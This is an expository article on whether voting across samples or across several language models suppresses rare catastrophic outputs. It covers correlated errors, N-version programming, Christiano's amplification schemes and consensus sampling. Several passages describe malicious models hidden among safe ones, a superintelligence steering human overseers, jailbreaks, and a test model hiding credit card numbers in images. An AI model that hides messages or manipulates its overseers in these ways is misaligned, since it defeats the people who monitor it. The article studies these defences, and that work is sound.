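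Stronger models show much the same pattern. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), an evaluation on the American law-school admission test, GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions five times each. A majority vote corrected 18 wrong first answers and changed no right ones to wrong, but when the model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Althoubi found that going from one sample to eight on competition mathematics removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models with reasoning and for those without. On the other benchmarks, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for models without reasoning.

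A better way of choosing among the samples would correct only some of the majority vote's errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examined votes over 16 responses from three models on 150 questions. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no rule for choosing among them could have succeeded.

### Changing the temperature

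Raising the temperature changes p(x). It makes samples more varied but not more independent, since they are already independent once the input is fixed. Suppose a single token decides between a good and a bad outcome. A higher temperature moves both probabilities towards one half but never swaps their order. At temperature 2, a bad token's probability rises from 0.1% to about 3.1%. A majority of three samples then fails 0.28% of the time, which is worse than one sample at temperature 1. If the bad token's probability starts at 60%, it falls only to 55%, so a majority vote still fails more often than a single sample at that temperature.

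Lowering the temperature has the same effect as voting in this simple case. At temperature 1/k, the probability of the bad token is exactly the failure rate of sampling until one answer leads by k votes, the rule used to solve the million-step Towers of Hanoi. For a decision that rests on one token, a temperature of 1/3 therefore gives the benefit of a three-vote lead with only one sample. Like voting, it also makes a bad token more likely if its probability is already above half, raising it from 60% to 77%, for example.

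The equivalence fails for longer outputs, because temperature acts on each token while a vote acts on finished answers. The most likely line of reasoning may lead to a wrong answer even though many less likely ones lead to the right one, and voting can then recover the right answer. Bahuguna's measurements suggest that useful variety comes from these differences in reasoning. When a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically favoured the letter it gave over the next-best option by odds of at least 780 million to one. Doubling the temperature at that point would still leave odds of about 28,000 to one, so the reasoning has probably determined the answer before the model states it.

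### Changing the prompt

Rewording the prompt can help where changing the temperature cannot, because it changes the input. If each voter receives a wording chosen at random from a set with the same meaning, each voter fails with probability p̄, the average of p(x) over the set. With many votes, the result then depends on whether p̄ exceeds one half, not on the wording the user chose. In the example with 25 wordings, p̄ is 0.0076, so three votes on random wordings fail about 0.017% of the time, compared with 0.38% when all three voters receive the user's own wording. Users who picked a safe wording face a slightly higher risk, because voters may now receive the dangerous one, but the overall failure rate falls by a factor of 22.

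That calculation assumes that only one wording in 25 is dangerous. For factual mistakes, the evidence is much less encouraging. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed the work of 53 people on a graduate course. They wrote their own prompts for models in the GPT-4.1 family and drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority was wrong. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, whatever the prompt, although usually only two or three people had asked the same question. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list. Shuffling the options between votes is an easy way to remove that cause of agreement.

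Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, varied the prompts they gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each question came from professional finance exams or a set of calculation problems and had three variants of a given kind, such as paraphrases, translations, added distracting text or different reasoning instructions. The models were wrong in 8.7% of cases. In 60% of those, the answers were highly consistent across the variants, and in nearly half, every variant produced the same wrong answer. Discarding the inconsistent cases, about one in ten, cut the error rate to 5.8%, but most of the errors remained among the consistent cases.

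Wording matters much less here than it did for the harmful requests that Angell and colleagues studied, though the comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ. A likely reason is that a decision to refuse can depend on how a request is worded, whereas a model that has a fact wrong will get it wrong however the question is phrased.

Giving a model relevant information has a larger effect than voting. Wind and colleagues tested both on the same eight models. Taking 20 votes cut the high-risk error rate from 9.4% to 9.1%. A single answer had a rate of 7.4% with passages retrieved from a radiology reference site, and 2.8% with an explanation written by a clinician, even though the explanation included a distracting sentence. A real system could retrieve such passages with an ordinary search, but it couldn't count on the 2.8% figure, because the clinician knew the right answers when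 writing.

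## Do different models fail on different inputs?

When a model makes the same mistake on every sample, another model may get the answer right, because its developer probably used different training data and a different training method. If three models vote and no two fail on the same input, the two that are right outvote the one that fails. Software engineers hoped the same would be true of programs written by different people, and they tested the idea long before anyone tried it with language models.

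### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and returns the majority result. Programs written by different people should contain different mistakes, unlike copies of a circuit, which all share any mistake in the diagram. The method used to be too expensive for most purposes. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again.

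In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

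Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been only about 127 such inputs.

Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the values. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version also failed on all 37. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all occurred at both universities, so copying is unlikely to explain them.

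Their counts also let us estimate how much voting would have helped. If we pick three of the 27 versions at random, at least two of them, enough to defeat a majority vote, fail on about 37 inputs in a million. That rate is 19 times lower than the average single version's, but more than 30 times higher than the roughly one in a million predicted by the usual assumption that versions fail independently. A vote of all 27 versions would never have failed, because at most eight failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method's reliability may be lower than the theory predicts, not that the method fails, and they pointed out that other programs might give different results.

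### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, why this happens even if the programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is therefore

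E[θ(x)²] = (E[θ(x)])² + Var(θ(x)).

The first term is the joint failure rate if versions failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Some inputs are always harder than others, so separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, the first term is about 0.5 in a million, but two randomly chosen versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, so the variance accounts for almost all of the joint failures.

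The same thing happened with repeated samples from one model, where the chance that two samples both fail is E[p(x)²]. With two different kinds of voter, A and B, each kind has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both fail becomes

E[θ_A(x)] × E[θ_B(x)] + Cov(θ_A(x), θ_B(x)).

The covariance can be negative, but only if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The two then fail together less often than independent voters would, so a mixed panel could in principle do better than an independent one. Small differences in how the voters were produced are probably not enough to achieve this. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that minor changes to the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent them.

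### Shared errors in language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models' errors. It covers 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

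When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, matched on 99.9% of their shared errors on Helm.

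More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of over 5 percentage points in matching errors, compared with only about 2 points for coming from the same company. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore also tends to select models that make the same mistakes.

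Some of this agreement comes from errors in the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong on a test of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and in six of the seven cases the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was right. On most of the 160 questions, the models agreed less and the official answer was usually right. Still, a mistake in an answer key makes every model that answers correctly appear to fail on the same question, so studies of shared errors probably exaggerate them somewhat.

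Shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. They also simulated up to 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms and unrelated rankings, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none, though some of them were presumably poor candidates, and some firms will have picked the same model.

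In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is a little too harsh. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote was much better than a model picked at random, and it would have ranked fifth among them. It lost to the best model partly because it weighted the weakest one, at 57.7%, equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and they infer from this that the group as a whole "knows" the answers. But each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.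 The 98.4% figure is therefore no evidence that a better voting rule could extract more knowledge from the models.

### The effective number of votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones. To calculate it, we score each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose each of k voters is wrong with probability p, and let φ be the correlation between two voters' scores, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same inputs.

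Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance φp(1 − p). The average of the k scores then has variance

(p(1 − p) / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ),

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also sets out. With m independent voters, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, m approaches 1/φ and never exceeds it. If φ is 0.25, even a thousand voters are worth fewer than four.

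In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and voted, without discussion, on whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer from 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number only to about 2.6.

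All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been 0.04. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, so unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time. With independent errors, they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a developer would need an answer key to know in advance which model that was.

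Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. It was 1.99 on a test with more clear-cut answers, where the models had to pick the better of two responses.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between them only slightly. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering increased the average correlation.

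*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their errors were more correlated within model families (0.67) than between them (0.53). By a related measure, the 17 models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, so a mistake common to that family received at least five votes.

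### Why a low correlation is not reassuring

The effective number of votes describes how noisy the average vote is. It is much less informative about how often a majority fails, especially if failures are rare. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation between two randomly chosen versions was only about 0.018, so by the formula, three versions were equivalent to 2.9 independent ones. But a majority of three failed more than 30 times as often as it would have if the versions had failed independently. When failures are very rare, independent voters hardly ever fail together, so even a small overlap in the voters' failures can account for nearly all the failures of a majority vote.

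Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a majority vote fails, because a majority of five fails only when at least three voters fail together. Suppose five voters each fail on 1% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. In one such panel, no more than two voters fail together on any input, so the majority never fails. In another, all five fail together on about one input in 1,000 and otherwise fail independently, so the majority fails at least that often. Both panels have the same individual failure rates, correlations and effective number of votes (about 3.6).

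When ordinary mistakes are much more common than catastrophic ones, the correlation between models' errors can be close to zero even if the models share every catastrophic failure. Suppose nine models each make harmless mistakes on 10% of inputs, independently of one another, and all return the same catastrophic output on a further 1 in 10,000. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.001, and the effective number of votes is 8.9, almost the 9 that fully independent models would give. The panel still returns the catastrophic output every time, because all nine models vote for it.

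The studies of language models above measured ordinary errors, often at rates of 10% to 40%. They show that different models fail on many of the same inputs, but they can't show whether one-in-a-million catastrophic failures overlap more or less than ordinary errors do.

### Limits that more voters cannot remove

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far a vote can reduce errors if all the voters are affected by a common factor. In their model, voter j gets a score for each input,

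Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j.

All voters share U, which can be thought of as how easy the input is, while ξ_j is specific to voter j. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The voter errs if its score falls below a threshold, set so that each voter errs with probability ε. The latent correlation ρ controls how much U affects the score.

With a very large number of voters, the individual parts average out, and the majority errs whenever U alone is low enough. Its error rate approaches

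Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For ε = 1%, Φ⁻¹(ε) is −2.33. With ρ = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives −3.29, and Φ(−3.29) is about 0.05%. However many voters the aggregate has, it still fails on about one input in 2,000. Latent correlation isn't the same as φ, and in this example φ is only about 0.12.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for 12 models on medical questions, and 0.90 for models that judged whether film reviews were positive. At 0.90, aggregation could reduce an individual error rate of 1% only to about 0.7%.

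Shared failures can be modeled more crudely as common-cause failures, which affect all the voters at once. Suppose each voter fails on one input in 1,000, and 10% of those failures have a common cause. All the voters then fail together on one input in 10,000. A majority of three fails on about 102 inputs in a million, as it did with the single model that always failed on one input in 10,000. If all the failures were independent, it would fail on 3 in a million.

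The table compares these assumptions for voters that each fail on one input in 1,000.

| How the failures are related | Failures per million, three votes | Failures per million, very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 0 |
| Shared factor with ρ = 0.5 | about 140 | 6 |
| 10% have a common cause | 102 | 100 |

With three voters each, the shared-factor panel does worst of the three panels. With very many voters, it does far better than the common-cause panel, because some voters still succeed on most difficult inputs and a large enough panel finds the majority, whereas a common cause makes every voter fail. The shared-factor model also predicts a larger proportional reduction in failures as individual failures get rarer. At an individual rate of one in a million, it predicts that a very large panel would fail on about one in 100 billion inputs. Turkmen and colleagues found that their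 model closely matched the pattern of joint errors on the medical questions, but the models they tested were wrong on 17% to 34% of questions. The match is therefore not evidence about very rare failures, where a few common causes could matter much more.

If a share β of each voter's failures has a common cause, a vote can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/β. Reducing the rate from one in 1,000 to one in a billion would require that no more than one failure in a million be shared. Common causes include an error that many models learned from the same web pages, a faulty document that all the voters read, and an attack that works on several models.

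Showing that β is small takes a lot of evidence. A developer who has collected 300 failures of one model, none of them shared by the others, can be 95% confident only that β is below about 1%. Measuring joint failures directly is no easier. If two models each fail on one in a million inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together on one in a trillion, a rate no feasible test could confirm. Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to take it for granted.

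### How much worse can a vote be?

Voting can also increase the error rate, but to no more than twice that of the average voter. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives a short proof. When the majority is wrong on an input, at least half of the voters are wrong on it. If the voters' average error rate is 1%, then the share of voters that are wrong, averaged over all inputs, is also 1%. That share can therefore reach one half on at most 2% of inputs, because more would push the average above 1%.

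A panel gets close to the limit when its errors fall in the worst possible pattern. Suppose a panel has three voters, and each pair fails together on a different 1% of inputs. Each voter is then wrong on 2% of inputs, but the majority is wrong on 3%. With many voters, the majority's error rate can approach twice that of each voter.

The bound is reassuring for a developer who would otherwise pick a model at random, but less so for one who already has a very reliable model. If that model fails on one in a million inputs and two others fail together on one in 1,000, a majority vote of the three also fails on one in 1,000.

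The bound also assumes that each question has one right answer, or that the voters judge whether something is acceptable. It doesn't apply when many acceptable outputs split the vote, as in the earlier example with seven acceptable answers.

### Choosing and weighting the voters

A plain vote ignores what the developer may know about the voters. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that if the voters' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed, the best possible rule gives a voter with accuracy x the weight

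ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)),

where K is the number of possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. One 90% model therefore outvotes two 70% models.

Measuring a model's accuracy normally requires an answer key. Ai and colleagues instead estimate it from how the models' answers correlate with one another, then use the estimates to weight the models' votes. With four models, this method beat a plain vote on all three tasks they tried. It also beat the best single model at predicting which response people prefer (73.7% against 73.1%) and which women would drop out of a maternal health programme (85.8% against 85.3%). On MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, it scored 90.4%, below the best model's 91.0%.

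Weights that work well on one task may not work on another. Kohli tried several weighting methods on the nine-model panel. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have had. A method that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than a plain vote on another.

Choosing the panel more carefully can also help. Turkmen and colleagues built panels one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers gave the most new information about the right answer. On the medical questions, the best panel had five models and an error rate of 16.3%. The five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0%, mainly because four of them came from OpenAI and tended to be wrong on the same questions. But a rule that put too much weight on avoiding similar models picked several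 weak ones, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Bugaud tried giving each family of models one vote, after an internal vote within the family. This raised accuracy by 18 to 26 percentage points on questions where the best model had been outvoted, but lowered it somewhat on easier questions. A version that gave stronger families more weight still did worse than an ordinary weighted vote on questions about text in images. A more elaborate method used a small trained model to score each candidate answer, taking into account how many families supported it and how accurate its supporters were. On one benchmark, it reached 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best single model and 64.0% for the weighted vote. Mixed panels can therefore beat their best member, although the gains in these studies are usually a percentage point or two at most.

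Improvements of this size are useful for accuracy, but catastrophic outputs that several voters share are harder to suppress. Ai and colleagues also looked at the MMLU questions on which at least two of their four models chose the same wrong option. A plain vote was right on 17% of these, and their weighted vote on 25%. If every voter returns the same catastrophic output, any weighted vote returns it too.

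## How can samples be combined when no two are alike?

Long answers can't be counted like votes, because they almost never match word for word. Suppose that whenever two replies from one model have matched so far, their next tokens also match 90% of the time. Over 200 tokens, the complete replies match about once in 1.4 billion pairs. Ten samples therefore give ten different replies with one vote each. If the aggregate breaks the tie at random, it returns a catastrophic reply exactly as often as a single sample would.

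*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why methods that work for short answers fail on long ones. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and changing one token alters the probabilities of all the later ones. A single detail can also make a text harmful. In the paper's example, the advice in one reply is to clean a surface with bleach and water, and in the other it is to use bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic gas when mixed. The two replies also open with different words, but that difference is harmless.

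Their own system has several models, each trained on a separate part of a dataset, vote on the next token. The software adds the winner to the text, and the models vote again. If two models out of three continue "bleach and" with "water", then "ammonia" loses. But the models never vote on complete answers. A model that loses an early vote has to continue a text it would not have started, so the system can combine parts of three sensible plans into one incoherent answer.

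### Grouping answers by meaning

Another option is to count answers as matching if they mean the same thing. In universal self-consistency, a model receives all of its own samples and picks the one most consistent with the rest. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) tested how often this pick belongs to the most common group of answers. With ten answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B on seven benchmarks, a random pick belonged to that group 75% of the time and the model's own pick 79% of the time. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 86% and 90%. Both models therefore found the majority only about four percentage points more often than random choice did.

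Oh and Lee's alternative adds a few specially trained tokens to the end of each answer, uses the model's internal representation of them as a summary, and picks the answer whose summary is most similar to the others. The method found the majority 93% of the time for the smaller model and 97% for the larger, and added less than 1% to the running time.

Most other methods use an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software can then sort the answers into groups, which *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) treats as the counterpart of majority voting. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses a simple procedure in which the first answer starts a group and every answer similar enough to it joins. The first answer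 left over starts the next group, and this repeats until every answer has a group. If the similarity threshold is too loose, an answer about bleach and ammonia may end up in the same group as one about bleach and water. If it is too strict, every answer is alone in its group. A test of whether two answers imply each other can replace the threshold.

To choose one answer from the largest group, *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) returns the group's medoid, the answer most similar on average to the others. Discarding the smaller groups first is useful because stray answers can skew a choice based on similarity, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) also found.

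Ahmed and Elafifi tried this on three small models with up to 64 samples per prompt. It raised accuracy on maths problems by 10 to 29 percentage points, but on open-ended prompts it added at most 0.3 points on a ten-point quality scale, because the samples were too similar for the choice to matter. For their main model, the largest group of similar samples typically held 97% of the total, and all 64 replies to "Should I buy a horse?" fell into one group. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, its samples were much more varied, and the largest group held 38% of them. Raising the temperature to 1.5 restored some variety but lowered quality so much that the chosen answers scored 0.64 points below a single sample at the normal temperature.

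Similarity between samples is less of a problem for safety. If 63 replies are nearly identical and one is wildly different, the medoid will almost certainly be one of the 63. Choosing it may hardly change a quality score averaged over 120 prompts, but that average can't reflect a disaster that happens once in 10,000 samples.

The bigger problem is a catastrophic reply that looks like all the others. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that their measure counts answers as the same if they share a template but differ in substance. The advice to mix bleach with ammonia could therefore fall in the main group, and could even be its medoid. Grouping by meaning can suppress a catastrophic output only if the embedding captures the detail that makes it catastrophic. Grouping can also suppress a useful minority answer. If one sample in ten mentions a danger that the rest omit, the aggregate drops the warning.

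### Letting agents negotiate

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using the samples themselves to determine the final answer. He wanted to build a capable AI system out of many weaker agents, but their errors would compound, as errors do over a long task. Reliability amplification is the problem of turning an agent that usually works into one that works much more reliably.

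In Christiano's setup, a randomly drawn agent is malicious with probability ε and otherwise benign. The system draws three agents, which talk for a while and then each propose an action. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

With three benign agents, the outcome is fine. With two or three malicious ones, it is probably bad, but the probability of that is only about 3ε². The scheme's value depends on the cases with exactly one malicious agent, which have a probability of about 3ε. If the group chose at random, the malicious proposal would win a third of these cases, and the failure rate would be back at ε. If the benign agents always recognised the bad proposal, the failure rate would fall to about 3ε², as in a majority vote of three independent samples.

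Christiano thought the failure rate would fall to the order of ε² at best, and more likely by some constant factor. Suppose a lone malicious agent in a group of three gets its proposal through one time in ten. A failure rate of 1% then falls to about 0.32%. The process can be repeated with groups of three in place of single agents. If the groups are equally good at spotting bad proposals, three levels reduce the rate to about 0.03% using 27 agents, whereas three agents with perfect recognition would reach the same rate.

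Combining samples can suppress bad outputs only if the benign agents can agree. Christiano gives the example of an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. If agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1%. Ordinary redundant computing avoids this problem because all the working copies return the same result.

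The agents also need roughly equal abilities. In a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way. Even if the people reject its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. With three agents, the chance that at least one is malicious is about 3ε, so a very clever malicious agent could make the group less safe than a single agent.

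Sequences of actions are even harder to combine. Imagine three architects who take turns directing the same builders. Each has a different but good design in mind. If the builders lay the foundations for one design and its architect turns out to be a fraud, the other two can't take over, because they don't know how the rest of the house was supposed to go. Voting again at every step doesn't help. Christiano concluded that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on. But a mistake in that plan would then affect all of them.

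### Inputs on which the agent usually fails

Like any majority vote, the scheme would make things worse on inputs where the agent usually fails. Christiano's definitions exclude such inputs, because a benign agent has to be benign on every input. Reliability amplification therefore has a rather narrow target, an agent that occasionally behaves badly for reasons unrelated to what it was asked. It is hard to say what would cause such failures, other than random sampling.

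Christiano treated the bad inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, and measured progress by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than how many there are, because an attacker needs only one. He proposed breaking the input into pieces so that no agent ever sees all of it. For example, if an agent goes wrong whenever it reads a certain phrase, each word could go to a different agent, which would answer the others' questions about what that word means.

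*Universality and security amplification* explains why this might work. There is some simplest input that makes a single agent fail. If the group splits every input at least that complex into simpler pieces, each piece is safe, so an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on one agent. Groups made of groups would be even harder to attack, until no feasible attack was left. The argument needs a suitable definition of complexity and a proof that every input above some basic level can be split into simpler ones. It also assumes that a group behaves well if all its members do, which isn't true of every bureaucracy. Persuasive but wrong arguments are especially worrying, since some agent eventually has to judge the argument itself. Christiano later added a note that this way of splitting up the work cannot solve the problem on its own.

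### Comparing probabilities instead of texts

Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, compares how likely different models were to write the same text, so it needs no discussion or measure of similarity. Software can calculate this likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a model assigns to each token in turn. The result for an essay is always tiny, but the ratio between two models' results is informative. If one model gives an essay it wrote a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, and a second model gives the same essay 10⁻²⁰¹, the second was a tenth as likely to write it. If the second gives it 10⁻²⁶⁰, something in the essay is peculiar to the first model.

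The pointwise median is an example of how such comparisons help. For every possible output, we take the median of the probabilities that the models give it, then rescale these medians to add up to 1. This differs from taking the median of the outputs themselves, such as doses or robot movements. If most of the models are safe, a malicious minority can't push an output's median above the highest probability that any safe model gives it.

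How well this works depends on the safe models' overlap, the probability mass that they place on the same outputs. For two models it is

Δ = Σ min(p₁(y), p₂(y)), summed over all outputs y,

which is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. Kalai and colleagues prove that sampling from the median distribution gives an unsafe output with probability at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. But nobody knows how to sample from that distribution efficiently, so they designed a procedure that is practical to run.

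The developer supplies k models and chooses two numbers. The first, s, is how many of the models are assumed to be safe, although the developer doesn't need to know which. The second, R, is the maximum number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a sample y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).
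4. Otherwise, discard y and start another round, or abstain if this was round R.

Suppose there are only three possible outputs, A, B and C, and C is unsafe. Two models are safe and the third always returns C. With s = 2, one round works out as follows.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance that the round returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
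| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For A, the two smallest probabilities, 0 and 0.5, average 0.25. All three average about 0.37, and 0.25 divided by 0.37 is 0.68. For C, the two smallest probabilities are both 0, so the system draws it a third of the time but never returns it. Each round returns something with probability 0.45, so the chance of abstaining drops below 1% after eight rounds.

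The result depends heavily on s. With s = 3, the acceptance ratio is always 1, so the system returns C a third of the time. With s = 1, the system always abstains, because each of the three outputs has zero probability under at least one model.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof of safety is short. The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities, which is also the denominator of the acceptance ratio. The two cancel, so the chance that a round returns y is simply the average of the s smallest probabilities. That can't be more than the average over the s safe models, whichever ones they are. Adding up the unsafe outputs and allowing for R rounds gives

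P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the safest s models).

This holds for every prompt and for any definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to be able to recognise an unsafe output.

The bound is a multiple of the safe models' risk, so the method doesn't guarantee less risk than theirs. If all k models are copies of one model, every acceptance ratio is 1, and the system returns its first sample and fails with probability exactly p(x). A majority vote on whether outputs are acceptable could cut a small p(x) to about 3p(x)². Consensus sampling protects against a bad model hidden among good ones, but it doesn't make a single model's rare bad outputs any rarer. The system may do better than the safe models if each has its own bad outputs, since the acceptance step will tend to reject those, but the bound doesn't depend on this.

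A higher R makes abstention less likely but weakens the guarantee. With three models, two of them safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − Δ/2)ᴿ,

where Δ is the overlap of the two safe models. For an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9ᴿ, and it takes 44 rounds to get below 1%. The safety bound then allows 44 times the safe models' risk. If they produce an unsafe output once in a million times, the system may do so up to 44 times in a million.

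That figure is somewhat pessimistic. Later rounds matter only when the earlier ones returned nothing, and Kalai and colleagues' proof that their method makes the best possible trade implies a smaller factor,

(1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ) / Z,

where Z is the chance that a round returns something. An overlap of 0.2 means that Z is at least 0.1, so the factor is at most 9.9. A developer who doesn't know the overlap can rely only on 44. Either way, the guaranteed risk is higher than that of one safe model alone, and this is the price of not knowing which models are safe. Choosing one of the three models at random would be far worse, because a malicious model that always misbehaves would make a third of the outputs unsafe.

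The multiple matters much less if the safe models' risk is tiny. In a late 2025 talk, Adam Kalai guessed that a jailbreak might succeed against a current model perhaps 5% of the time, and pointed out that a bound of ten times that is not very useful. By contrast, an honest model is extremely unlikely to hide a particular secret message in a picture by accident, so even 44 times that risk is negligible.

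### Hidden messages in pictures

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material. They used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images token by token, and 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary runs of the model, and the third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in each image. The numbers were invisible to the eye, but a decoder recovered them from all 150 images from the third source.

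| Method | Abstained | Returned a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
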